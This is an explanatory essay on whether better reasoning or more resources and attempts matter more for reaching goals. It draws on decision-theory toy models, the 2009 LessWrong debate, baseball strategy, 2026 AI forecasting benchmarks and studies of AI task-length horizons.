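# Better Reasoning versus Resources, Attempts and Opportunities in Achieving Goals

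## The question and the terms it needs

People, organisations and machines reach their goals partly through accurate beliefs and good reasoning, and partly through money, tools, authority, time and repeated chances. How much each contributes matters to anyone deciding what to improve next, and to arguments about how much a more intelligent AI system could do. Economists, psychologists and decision theorists (who study how an agent should choose under uncertainty) have all worked on parts of this question, mostly under different names.

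Suppose Ruth and Paul each want to own a shop that is still trading after five years. Ruth judges streets, leases and prices well enough that a shop of hers has a 30 per cent chance of lasting that long, but she has money for only one. Each of Paul's shops has a 15 per cent chance, but he has money for three, one after another. If the shops' outcomes are independent, the chance that all three of Paul's fail is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. He therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of getting a lasting shop, compared with Ruth's 30 per cent. Ruth would have the better chance if Paul had money for only two shops, which would lower his chance to about 28 per cent, or if better judgement raised hers to 40 per cent, even if he still had money for three.

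### Terms

*Accuracy* is how close an agent's beliefs and probability estimates are to the truth. *Reasoning quality* is how well the agent draws conclusions and chooses actions from the information it has. An agent can have one without the other, as when a careful reasoner starts from false reports or a well-informed person acts foolishly. *Rationality* means the two together. It doesn't include success, because then rational agents would succeed by definition. *Intelligence*, the general ability to solve cognitive problems, is related to rationality, but psychologists measure it separately.

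*Resources* are whatever an agent can spend or command: money, material, time, computing power, authority and other people's help. An *attempt* is one try at a goal that allows further tries, like each of Paul's shops. *Breadth* is the number of independent opportunities an agent can apply its skill to, so an investor with forty unrelated holdings has more breadth than one with two.

*Irreducible error* is the error that remains in a prediction however well the agent uses the available information. If nobody can forecast which streets will flood, for example, better judgement won't help Ruth do it. Chess has an unusually good measure of skill, the *Elo rating*. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other.

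### Three claims that often travel together

People who doubt the value of better reasoning often treat three claims as one: that its returns diminish, that its returns stop, and that other things matter more. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

*Diminishing returns* means that each equal improvement in one factor adds less than the one before, with the other factors fixed. Factors other than reasoning can have diminishing returns too. Paul's first shop adds 15 percentage points to his chance of success, his second a little under 13 and his third a little under 11. Knowing only that reasoning has diminishing returns is not enough to decide what to improve, because the returns to the alternatives may be falling faster.

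A *threshold* is a level past which further gains add almost nothing. Claiming that a threshold exists is much stronger than claiming that returns diminish. With diminishing returns, a tenth year of training may add less than the first but still be well worth having.

The claim about the margin is that the next unit of money, health or opportunity would add more than the next unit of reasoning. This can be true even if returns to reasoning do not diminish. With a single shop, Ruth's chance of success equals the quality of her pick, so each extra point of judgement adds one point to her chance of success. But money for a second shop would raise that chance from 30 to 51 per cent, and few retail courses would raise it as much.

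### The dispute of 2009

Much of the informal argument on this subject goes back to a few days in April 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about thinking more accurately, whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been telling readers that "rationalists should win", and in *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009) he explained where the slogan came from.

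The source was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being that has predicted players' choices correctly 99 times out of 100 offers two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky reported that the dominant view in philosophy is that the player should take both, because the being has already filled the boxes and taking both always yields $1,000 more. But players who do this nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take the single box nearly always leave with $1 million. Yudkowsky concluded that if a supposedly irrational agent beats you systematically and predictably, you should reconsider what you call rational. He complained that readers had misread him as saying that people who call themselves rational will get what they want without effort or in spite of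 every disadvantage.

Several commenters objected that a rational agent maximises its *expected* result, and that a good choice can still lose. One of them imagined a world in which the lottery is the only way to become rich. Tickets cost more than they return on average, so sensible people do not buy them, and everyone who is rich chose badly and got lucky. The sensible people still do better on average. Studying how well the most successful people reason can therefore give the wrong answer about whether good reasoning helps. Clifton and a co-author later objected that "winning" offers very little guidance about which norms of reasoning to adopt. Both objections are reasons to define rationality separately from results and then ask how far it produces them.

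Six days after Yudkowsky's post, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander published the main reply. Alexander (2009), in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, granted that moving from hopeless irrationality to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person brings massive benefits. His target was formal training beyond that level, and he counted only practical benefits such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery. When another member had asked readers to list what the training had done for them, only a handful answered, and most of the answers were not very practical. Nor could Alexander find in history any tendency for successful people to have studied the subject formally. He guessed that the correlation between such training and success was "closer to 0.1 than to 1", perhaps 0.2 in a business like finance. (A correlation of 0.1 means that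 differences in one quantity account for about 1 per cent of the variation in the other.)

This was a guess, supported only by a short list of replies and some historical impressions. His explanations are more convincing. He thought most people already reason well enough where their own interests are at stake, even if their political or religious beliefs are wild. Much skill doesn't require explicit theory, and pool players, for example, never solve an equation. Success also depends on many other things, including height, hairstyle and social skills.

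His first explanation was *akrasia*, the failure to do what one has decided to do. He called it the most important limiting factor, using the phrase in the sense of a chemist's limiting reagent. A *limiting factor* is the input whose shortage holds back the result, however much of the others one adds. In the strict case, the result equals the smaller of two amounts. Suppose a person's plans would yield 80 units if she followed them fully, but she has only enough willpower for 50, so she gets 50. Better plans, worth 100, would still leave her at 50, while a little more willpower would take her to 60. It seems to her that reasoning has reached a threshold beyond which it no longer helps, but that threshold rises with her willpower.

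Willpower probably does not limit people this strictly. Alexander himself noted that someone who could reliably pick rising stocks would need only enough willpower to phone a broker. For most goals, a looser relation seems more plausible. If a person acts on half of her decisions, better decisions lose half their potential value but still help her considerably. Alexander tracked his own decisions for a few days and found something similar. He made fewer conscious decisions than he had supposed, almost never used the advanced techniques on them, and did not follow through consistently when he did. He admitted that the experiment was very poorly controlled.

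Anna Salamon, another writer on the site, answered him in the comments. She wrote that most people make predictably poor decisions in many parts of life. They spend years training for a career "to make more money" without looking up what the job pays or how likely they are to get it. They try to persuade others by describing the benefits to themselves. They tailgate to get home half a second sooner, yet stay out of the sea for fear of sharks. Intelligent people make these mistakes, and the mistakes do real harm, so her examples count against the idea that better reasoning stops helping much once a person has ordinary good sense. The career example also weakens the claim that willpower is what always holds people back, because looking up a salary takes hardly any. But her list doesn't show that general training removes such errors. Another commenter replied that a simple reminder of each mistake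 might work almost as well, with far less reading. Someone else asked whether it would be better to learn the pattern behind them all. Nobody in the exchange had data to decide between the two.

The same argument was then repeated for years. *No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* (2018) found no sign that the situation had changed, and reported that Alexander still agreed with his essay. *Rationality is not systematized winning* complained that the community had published essentially the same essay for a decade.

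In the most useful reply, *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, Falkovich (2019) asked how large an effect a correlation of 0.1 would represent. In a survey of Alexander's blog readers, the correlation between having come from LessWrong and income was −0.01. When Falkovich hypothetically raised the income of everyone who had come from LessWrong by 25 per cent, the correlation rose only to 0.02. He would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1. Incomes vary so much that a gain any individual would celebrate barely changes the correlation. A small correlation therefore does not show that an improvement is worthless to the person who makes it, but nor is it evidence that the improvement happened, because the survey recorded where readers came from and did not measure how well they reasoned.

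Falkovich estimated a gain of about 3 per cent a year, which compounds to roughly 25 per cent over eight years and a tripling by late middle age. Steady compounding is the opposite of diminishing returns, and he offered no measurements to support it. He also argued that slightly better judgement brings disproportionate gains when rare opportunities arise. His example was Bitcoin, which LessWrong users discussed when a coin cost less than a dollar. Of the survey's respondents who had come from LessWrong, 15 per cent had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency. Alexander gave the community a C because so many had missed the chance, while Falkovich gave it an A because, by his estimate, at most 1 per cent of Americans had done as well. Falkovich's comparison overstates the benefit of the training, since readers of a technical forum heard about Bitcoin early whether or not they reasoned well.

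### Species, civilisation, individual

Some of the confidence in reasoning comes from inferring that, because intelligence lets humans dominate other animals, a more intelligent person will dominate other people. *On the Power of Intelligence and Rationality* (2009) accepts the premise but rejects the inference. It grants that general intelligence transformed the prospects of the species, and that science did the same for western Europe, but points out that what works at one level can fail at another. For example, states long settled disputes by war, but a person who attacks a neighbour to settle a dispute goes to prison.

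The historical examples are shaky. Commenters argued that Europe's early conquests owed more to disease, organised violence and divide-and-rule politics than to science. The author conceded the role of disease in the Americas but noted that in Africa it had worked against the Europeans. The post also used Hitler's rise to power as proof that an individual can succeed without reason. Commenters objected that he had studied public speaking closely and watched recordings of himself to improve, so he reasoned well about a narrow skill that mattered, even though he reasoned badly about much else.

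The distinction still holds after these corrections, because the benefits of a good idea may not go to the person who has it. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Evidence about what intelligence did for a country or a species therefore cannot show what a given gain in intelligence would do for one agent acting alone.

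### What else the effort could buy

Later writers turned from asking whether training works to asking what it displaces. In *Why Don't Rationalists Win?*, Zerner (2015) listed hard work, an early start, opportunity, and the ambition to attempt something difficult as other contributors to success. He thought that people with deep knowledge of one field and little general rationality often do very well. *Winning doesn't need to flow through increases in rationality* gives the example of Alice, an imaginary altruist who wants to reduce suffering. Some early reading on clear thinking may help her a lot, but after that she may gain more from closer friendships, better physical or mental health, higher ambitions or a project that excites her. The post allows that *perfect* rationality would do more for Alice than any of these, so its claim is about her next step, not the total value of reasoning.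 It also says, without giving evidence, that gains in rationality probably have diminishing returns. When a commenter objected that nobody really believes the opposite, the author partly agreed.

The question returned in 2026 because AI systems had begun to outdo specialists in parts of mathematics and programming while employment and output changed far less. Some writers asked whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Patel added that "the ability to achieve goals" defines power rather than intelligence, and that power among people comes largely from authority and trust.

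A fair comparison needs a common unit. The simplest is an exchange rate, which is how much of each factor produces the same result as a given gain in accuracy. For Ruth, a second shop is worth as much as raising the quality of her only pick from 30 to 51 per cent. For Paul, who already has three shops, a fourth is worth only as much as raising the quality of each of his picks from 15 to about 19.5 per cent. The rate depends on what an agent already has, and the agent must still consider how much money or effort each improvement would take. When one input strictly limits the result, there is no exchange rate, because no amount of the plentiful input can make up for the scarce one.

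## How accuracy turns into results, and where the gains shrink

A more accurate belief improves a result only if it changes what someone does. If Ruth learns that one of her shops has a 34 per cent chance of lasting rather than 30, but would have signed the same lease either way, the information doesn't improve her result. Decision theorists therefore value information by the choices it changes. They define the *value of information* as the result an agent can expect if she learns something before choosing, minus the result she can expect if she chooses without learning it.

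Suppose Ruth can rent on Mill Street, where her shop has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, or on Bridge Street, where the chance is 50 per cent if the council opens a bus route and 10 per cent if it does not. She thinks the route has a 40 per cent chance of opening, so her shop's overall chance on Bridge Street is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10, or 26 per cent, and she chooses Mill Street. If she could learn the council's decision first, she would rent on Bridge Street when the route was coming and on Mill Street when it was not. Her shop's chance of lasting would then be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30, or 38 per cent, which is 8 percentage points higher than without the knowledge. If the chance on Bridge Street were only 28 per cent with the route, knowing the decision would not help, because she would rent on Mill Street either way.

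Now suppose her only source is a contact at the council who is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever way the decision goes. When he tells her that the route is coming, its probability rises to 50 per cent, which makes Bridge Street exactly as good as Mill Street. His tip never gives her a reason to switch, so it is worthless. A contact who is right 75 per cent of the time is worth 3 points, and one who is always right is worth 8. For this single choice, greater accuracy adds nothing until it passes 60 per cent, and then adds steadily. Diminishing returns appear when an agent faces many choices, some close and others not.

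### What a wrong probability costs

A series of bets is the simplest model of many choices. Each bet pays 1 if an event with true probability *p* happens and nothing otherwise. A seller offers the bet at price *t*, and an agent who believes the probability is *q* buys whenever *t* is below *q*. Her expected profit from buying is *p* − *t*, whatever she believes.

Suppose she underestimates the probability, so that *q* is below *p*. At prices below *q* she buys, and at prices above *p* she refuses, and she is right both times. Her error costs her something only when the price falls between *q* and *p*, where she turns down a bet that would have earned her *p* − *t* on average. (If she overestimates, she buys bets that lose money, and the sums come out the same.)

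If every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that a price falls in the gap equals the size of the gap. The profit she misses ranges evenly from the full size of the gap down to zero, so on average it is half the gap. Multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by its average cost gives

expected loss = (*p* − *q*)² / 2.

With a true probability of 0.7, three estimates work out as follows.

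| Estimate | Chance of a wrong choice | Average cost of a wrong choice | Expected loss per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |

With a smaller error, the agent makes fewer wrong choices and loses less on each, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Each halving therefore saves only a quarter of what the previous one saved. If 0.7 is perfect, going from 0.5 to 0.6 saves 0.015 per bet, and going from 0.6 to 0.65 saves 0.00375. Steps of equal size also save less as the error shrinks. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 saves 0.005, a third of what going from 0.5 to 0.6 saved.

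An agent who knew the true probability would make 0.245 per offer on average. The agent who believes it is 0.5 makes 0.225, about 92 per cent of that, and the one who believes it is 0.65 makes more than 99 per cent. There is no strict threshold, since the loss reaches zero only when the error does, but the remaining gain soon becomes tiny compared with what the agent already makes.

The size of this small gain depends on the stakes and the prices. On bets of £10 million, the last 0.00125 is worth £12,500 each time, which may well pay for a better forecast. If other buyers are well informed, prices may cluster near the true probability, say between 0.65 and 0.75. An agent who believes 0.65 then never buys and misses all the available profit, although the same error lost her only half a per cent of it when prices were spread evenly. The formula also applies to each bet separately, so it doesn't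 cover plans in which errors compound over many steps.

### The flat maximum

Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how much stock to hold or how heavily to weigh rent against passing trade. If the graph of results against choices is a smooth curve, it is nearly level around its peak, so a choice close to the best one gets nearly the best result. Decision analysts call this the *flat maximum*.

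Much of the evidence concerns formulas that predict something by adding up weighted clues. *NIPS Workshop on Imperfect Decision Makers 2016* (Guy, 2016) includes two papers that tested such formulas on real data. In one, Lichtenberg and Şimşek review psychology research from the 1970s and 1980s, in which von Winterfeldt and Edwards, among others, found that a wide range of weights predicts almost as well as the best ones. Psychologists call a formula an *improper linear model* if its weights have not been optimised, for example if it weights every clue equally. Dawes concluded in 1979 that picking the right clues and knowing which way each one points matter more than finding the best weights.

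Suppose a street's prospects depend 60 per cent on passing trade and 40 per cent on cheap rent, and that the two are unrelated and on the same scale. If Ruth weights them equally, her scores for different streets will have a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal scores. If she keeps the equal weights but wrongly treats high rent as a good sign, the correlation falls to about 0.20. Equal weights also help when data are scarce, because weights estimated from a few cases will be partly wrong.

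Lichtenberg and Şimşek point out that some of the older studies tested formulas on the same data used to fit them, which makes any formula look better than it is. In their own test on 60 data sets, simple formulas often predicted better than modern statistical methods, especially when there were few examples to learn from. For almost every data set, at least one simple formula did well, but no single formula did well on all of them, so someone still has to work out which one to use.

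In the other paper, Buckmann and Şimşek measured how much accuracy people give up by using rules of thumb. They took 56 data sets, on subjects from sport to ecology, and had each method judge which of two items ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two stocks would return more. One rule of thumb counted the clues in favour of each item. Another checked the clues in order of reliability and used only the first that distinguished the two items. They compared these rules with other methods, including some of the strongest statistical learning methods then available. At every amount of training data, the best rule of thumb came within 3.7 percentage points of the best method on average. With 90 training comparisons, the rule that used only one clue was right 75.8 per cent of the time, and the best method 77.7 per cent. That rule needed 0.4 seconds of computing for all the data sets,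 while the best method needed a minute and another method nearly five hours.

Very different methods all stopped below 80 per cent, so much of the remaining error probably came from information the clues left out, and cleverer use of the same clues would not have removed it. The result also has a narrow scope. Choosing between two items is easier than estimating a quantity, as Buckmann and Şimşek themselves suggest, and in their tests a computer had already learned from examples which way each clue pointed.

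### When people are far from the peak

The flat maximum helps only those already near it, and baseball teams around 2000 were not. In *The Book*, Tango and colleagues calculated how many runs a team could expect to score in the rest of an inning from each situation. With a runner on first base and nobody out, the figure was 0.953. A successful steal of second base raised it to 1.189, and a failed attempt lowered it to 0.297. A failure lost nearly three times as many runs as a success gained, so a team had to succeed at least 73.5 per cent of the time to avoid losing runs. In any given season, perhaps five to ten of the thirty teams did better than that, while the rest broke even or lost runs by trying to steal.

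A team that often tried to steal bases and was caught too often lost about one win a season. Unwise bunts and intentional walks and a poor batting order brought the total to roughly three wins out of 162 games, and four or five is a reasonable guess for all of a manager's decisions together. An average team won 81 games and one that reached the play-offs usually won about 95, so five wins, though only 3 per cent of the season, covered more than a third of the gap. A team could also try to gain those wins by buying better players. In 2002, among the 240 positions other than pitcher across the league, only two players were worth five wins more than average, and their teams paid them $22 million and $15 million, at a time when $1 million was good pay for a manager.

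Most of the gain needed little skill. A manager could have recovered about 2.8 of those three wins with a better batting order and crude rules such as never stealing and never bunting. Working out exactly when to steal might have added a few tenths of a win more. Yet teams made about as many sacrifice bunts in 2011 as in 1999, long after statisticians had shown that teams overused them, and cut back sharply only after that. This counts against Alexander's suggestion that people already reason well enough where their own interests are at stake. Teams cared a great deal about winning, but luck affects a season's results so much that a manager could repeat the same mistake for years without noticing the harm.

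### Knowing the wrong things

An agent can also know a great deal that is irrelevant to her choices. Writing for Econlib in August 2020, the economist Bryan Caplan answered his colleague Tyler Cowen, who had long asked him why he wasn't rich if he was so good at winning bets about public questions. Caplan imagined an investor who in March 2020 foresaw every country's output and unemployment and the true number of coronavirus deaths. With this knowledge, Caplan himself would have expected share prices to fall by at least two-thirds and stay there. By August they had almost recovered, and an investor who had borrowed to bet on a fall could have lost everything.

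Caplan concluded that markets reward specific facts more than an accurate general picture. Someone who wanted to get rich would rather know which company would make the first coronavirus vaccine than when it would arrive, though the date mattered far more to everyone else. An investor who knew the company would know which shares to buy. The example slightly overstates the contrast, since the date would have been useful to anyone thinking of buying airline shares. But it explains how a person can be unusually accurate about the world and earn nothing from it. Caplan added that far more able people compete to become billionaires than to understand the big picture. A commenter thought this weakened Caplan's case, because a good record is weaker evidence of exceptional judgement when few able people compete.

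### Limits set by the world

Even an agent who cares about the right question and reasons perfectly will make some errors. The usual measure of a forecast, the *Brier score*, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For an event with true probability *p*, a forecaster who says *q* can expect a score of

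*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second part is the error that better reasoning could remove, and it is exactly twice the expected loss in the betting model. The first part is irreducible error, which is 0.21 when the true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.5 in that case can expect a score of 0.25, so irreducible error makes up most of the score even for this poor forecast.

Irreducible error depends on the information available, so new information can lower it but better reasoning cannot. It is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, for Ruth, who gives the bus route a 40 per cent chance, but close to zero for a clerk who has already seen the council vote.

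In a chaotic system, even new information helps less and less, because small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, for example, they would grow about a thousandfold in twenty days. Forecasting twenty days further ahead would then require measuring the starting conditions about a thousand times more precisely, and forecasting forty days further would require about a million times more precision. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

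In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, used a similar idea to argue that intelligence itself has a ceiling. In a passage quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence is how efficiently an agent turns information into skilled action, and that efficiency cannot exceed 100 per cent. Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly a sphere. If an agent already gets 90 per cent of what its information allows, more intelligence can improve its results by at most a ninth.

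For a fixed task and fixed information, Chollet must be right that a bound exists. In the betting model, nobody can make more than 0.245 per offer. But this doesn't show how close people are to the bound. Chollet accepted that even clever individuals have not reached it. He also accepted that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thought people could get most of these from external tools. Smith replied that AI could still bring large gains through those advantages.

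The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a prediction that is easier to test: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple software. In a passage that Noahpinion also quotes, they accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but argue that few real-world tasks are like it. In many others, they write, irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

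### The forecasting results of 2026

AI systems would refute that prediction only if they were clearly ahead of a trained team on geopolitical questions. None of the main 2026 results meets all of these conditions, but several meet some.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI systems, or "bots", on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots did clearly worse, scoring −20.03. In spring 2026, on 99 questions, they scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone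 would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number (3.47, from 21 questions) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51, from 63) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02, from nine). Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The questions covered geopolitics and elections, among other subjects, but Metaculus did not score these separately, so the overall near-tie may hide a human or AI lead on them. Individually, people still did better in summer, when four professionals beat every bot. Having more bots did not make up for lower quality, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

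*ForecastBench*, a running test of AI forecasting, uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, as its human standard. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

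Half of the overall score comes from *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. In early results, seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The questions suit a machine because answering them mostly involves looking up past figures and working out how often something usually happens. Some concern armed conflict, but projecting a count of clashes from past figures is a different task from judging whether a particular government will go to war.

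The *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, are a better test of the prediction because many of them are about one-off events. In April 2026 the superforecasters were still well ahead on these, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system was slightly ahead of them. The April gap of 0.02 was proportionally large, but by the betting formula it is worth only 1% of the stake on each bet when prices are evenly spread.

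The human data in this comparison are weak. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. According to *The copier line*, only 57 resolved market questions count as much toward the superforecasters' score as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with how superforecasters performed at one point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

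Another weakness of market questions is that a system can score well by repeating the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) claimed that leading AI models contributed almost nothing of their own on these questions, while superforecasters contributed far more. The paper is self-published and relies on a single round of human forecasts, so it deserves little weight by itself. But it does test whether forecasts add information beyond the market price, which a ranking by Brier score does not measure.

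The most widely reported result was the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. The questions covered topics such as the oil price, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on new data centres. Some questions in recent Cups have been political, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one for which an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. First place does not show how much better, if at all, an AI system is than trained people on such questions. The human entrants were not necessarily the best available,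 and the contest covered only four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

The same essay attributes the machines' success mainly to the amount of research they can do, since an AI system can do a week of a person's work in half an hour. If so, some of the improvement comes from using more information, which lowers the irreducible error itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives less reason to expect a ceiling on these gains, at least until useful sources run out.

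Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasters with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, the day before the November 2026 vote in 16 US Senate races. No AI system took part. The superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 to the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat would win an undecided race in Alaska. This suggests that more accurate forecasts than the market's were possible. The evidence is thin, though. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters were more confident than the market in Democrats who won, so one national swing could account for much of their lead.

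Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, because AI systems have roughly matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. Their reason, that people are already near the limit, is more doubtful. If it were right, AI systems should catch up and then stop improving. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Metaculus bots closed almost the whole gap, and the next season brought no measurable change. A limit would produce that pattern, but so would one noisy season during a steady rise. Forecasts over several years are even harder to judge, because capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

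People making decisions most often need conditional forecasts, which none of these tests measured. Someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would follow from each, and the probability of an election result may not affect her choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

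## Where small gains in accuracy have large effects

The squared-loss formula treats each bet separately, so its quickly shrinking gains apply only where an error harms only the decision in which it occurs. Elsewhere, improvements that look trivial on a single decision can be worth a great deal. In a long calculation, one wrong figure makes every later total wrong. In a contest, a slightly worse entry may earn nothing. A bad enough mistake can also prevent an agent from making any more decisions.

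### Long chains

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing it is *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives ln 0.5 / ln *p*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
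| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

On a 100-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one point, adds 54 percentage points to the chance of success. The next tenfold cut in errors adds only 9 points, because the agent already completes most tasks of that length. Returns therefore diminish if the task stays the same, but the task length in the last column keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold cut in errors. The value of the extra accuracy depends on whether someone wants longer tasks done.

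The formula also assumes that mistakes cannot be corrected. If an agent with 99 per cent accuracy at each step catches and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand fails for good. The length of task it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes to begin with.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to large language models. The length of task a model can complete may keep doubling while its gains in accuracy halve. Raising accuracy per step from 98.92 to 99.46 per cent doubles the length from 64 steps to 128, and a gain half that size, to 99.73 per cent, doubles it again to 256. Some people had doubted that building bigger models was worth the money, because the models were improving less and less on tests made of short questions.

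To see whether real systems behave like this, the researchers designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each system a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the system had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of size). All had to answer without writing out any working.

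All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its average accuracy over those turns must have been about 95.5 per cent or lower. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that did just as well on the first turn. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though with at most four sizes in a family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a law to it.

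Accuracy also fell as the turns went by, which breaks the formula's assumption that *p* is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues controlled the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns shown to the model. Even with a fully correct record, these models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the record contained, the further accuracy fell. Length barely affected much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

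The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. At turn 100, these versions were about as accurate when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were correct. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

In a final test, the researchers looked for the longest list of numbers that leading systems of 2025 could add up in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99 and 99.95 per cent accuracy per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points corresponds to a fivefold difference in length. The formula treats the sum as a single chain of steps, but a system can split it into parts and add them separately. Real work also offers many more ways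 to go wrong, and more chances to notice mistakes, than adding numbers from a list.

### Do AI systems fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, has collected data on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the *80% time horizon* is the equivalent for an 80% chance. Neither measures how long the AI system works, which is usually much less.

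In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that these results follow the chain formula, with each minute of human time as a step. A system would then have the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a system that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system of the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

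Ord's proposal, which implies that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, fits Claude Mythos Preview less well. METR added this Anthropic system to its chart in May 2026 and puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon should therefore be at least about 5 hours, whereas METR's figure is 3 hours 6 minutes. One poor fit would prove little, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

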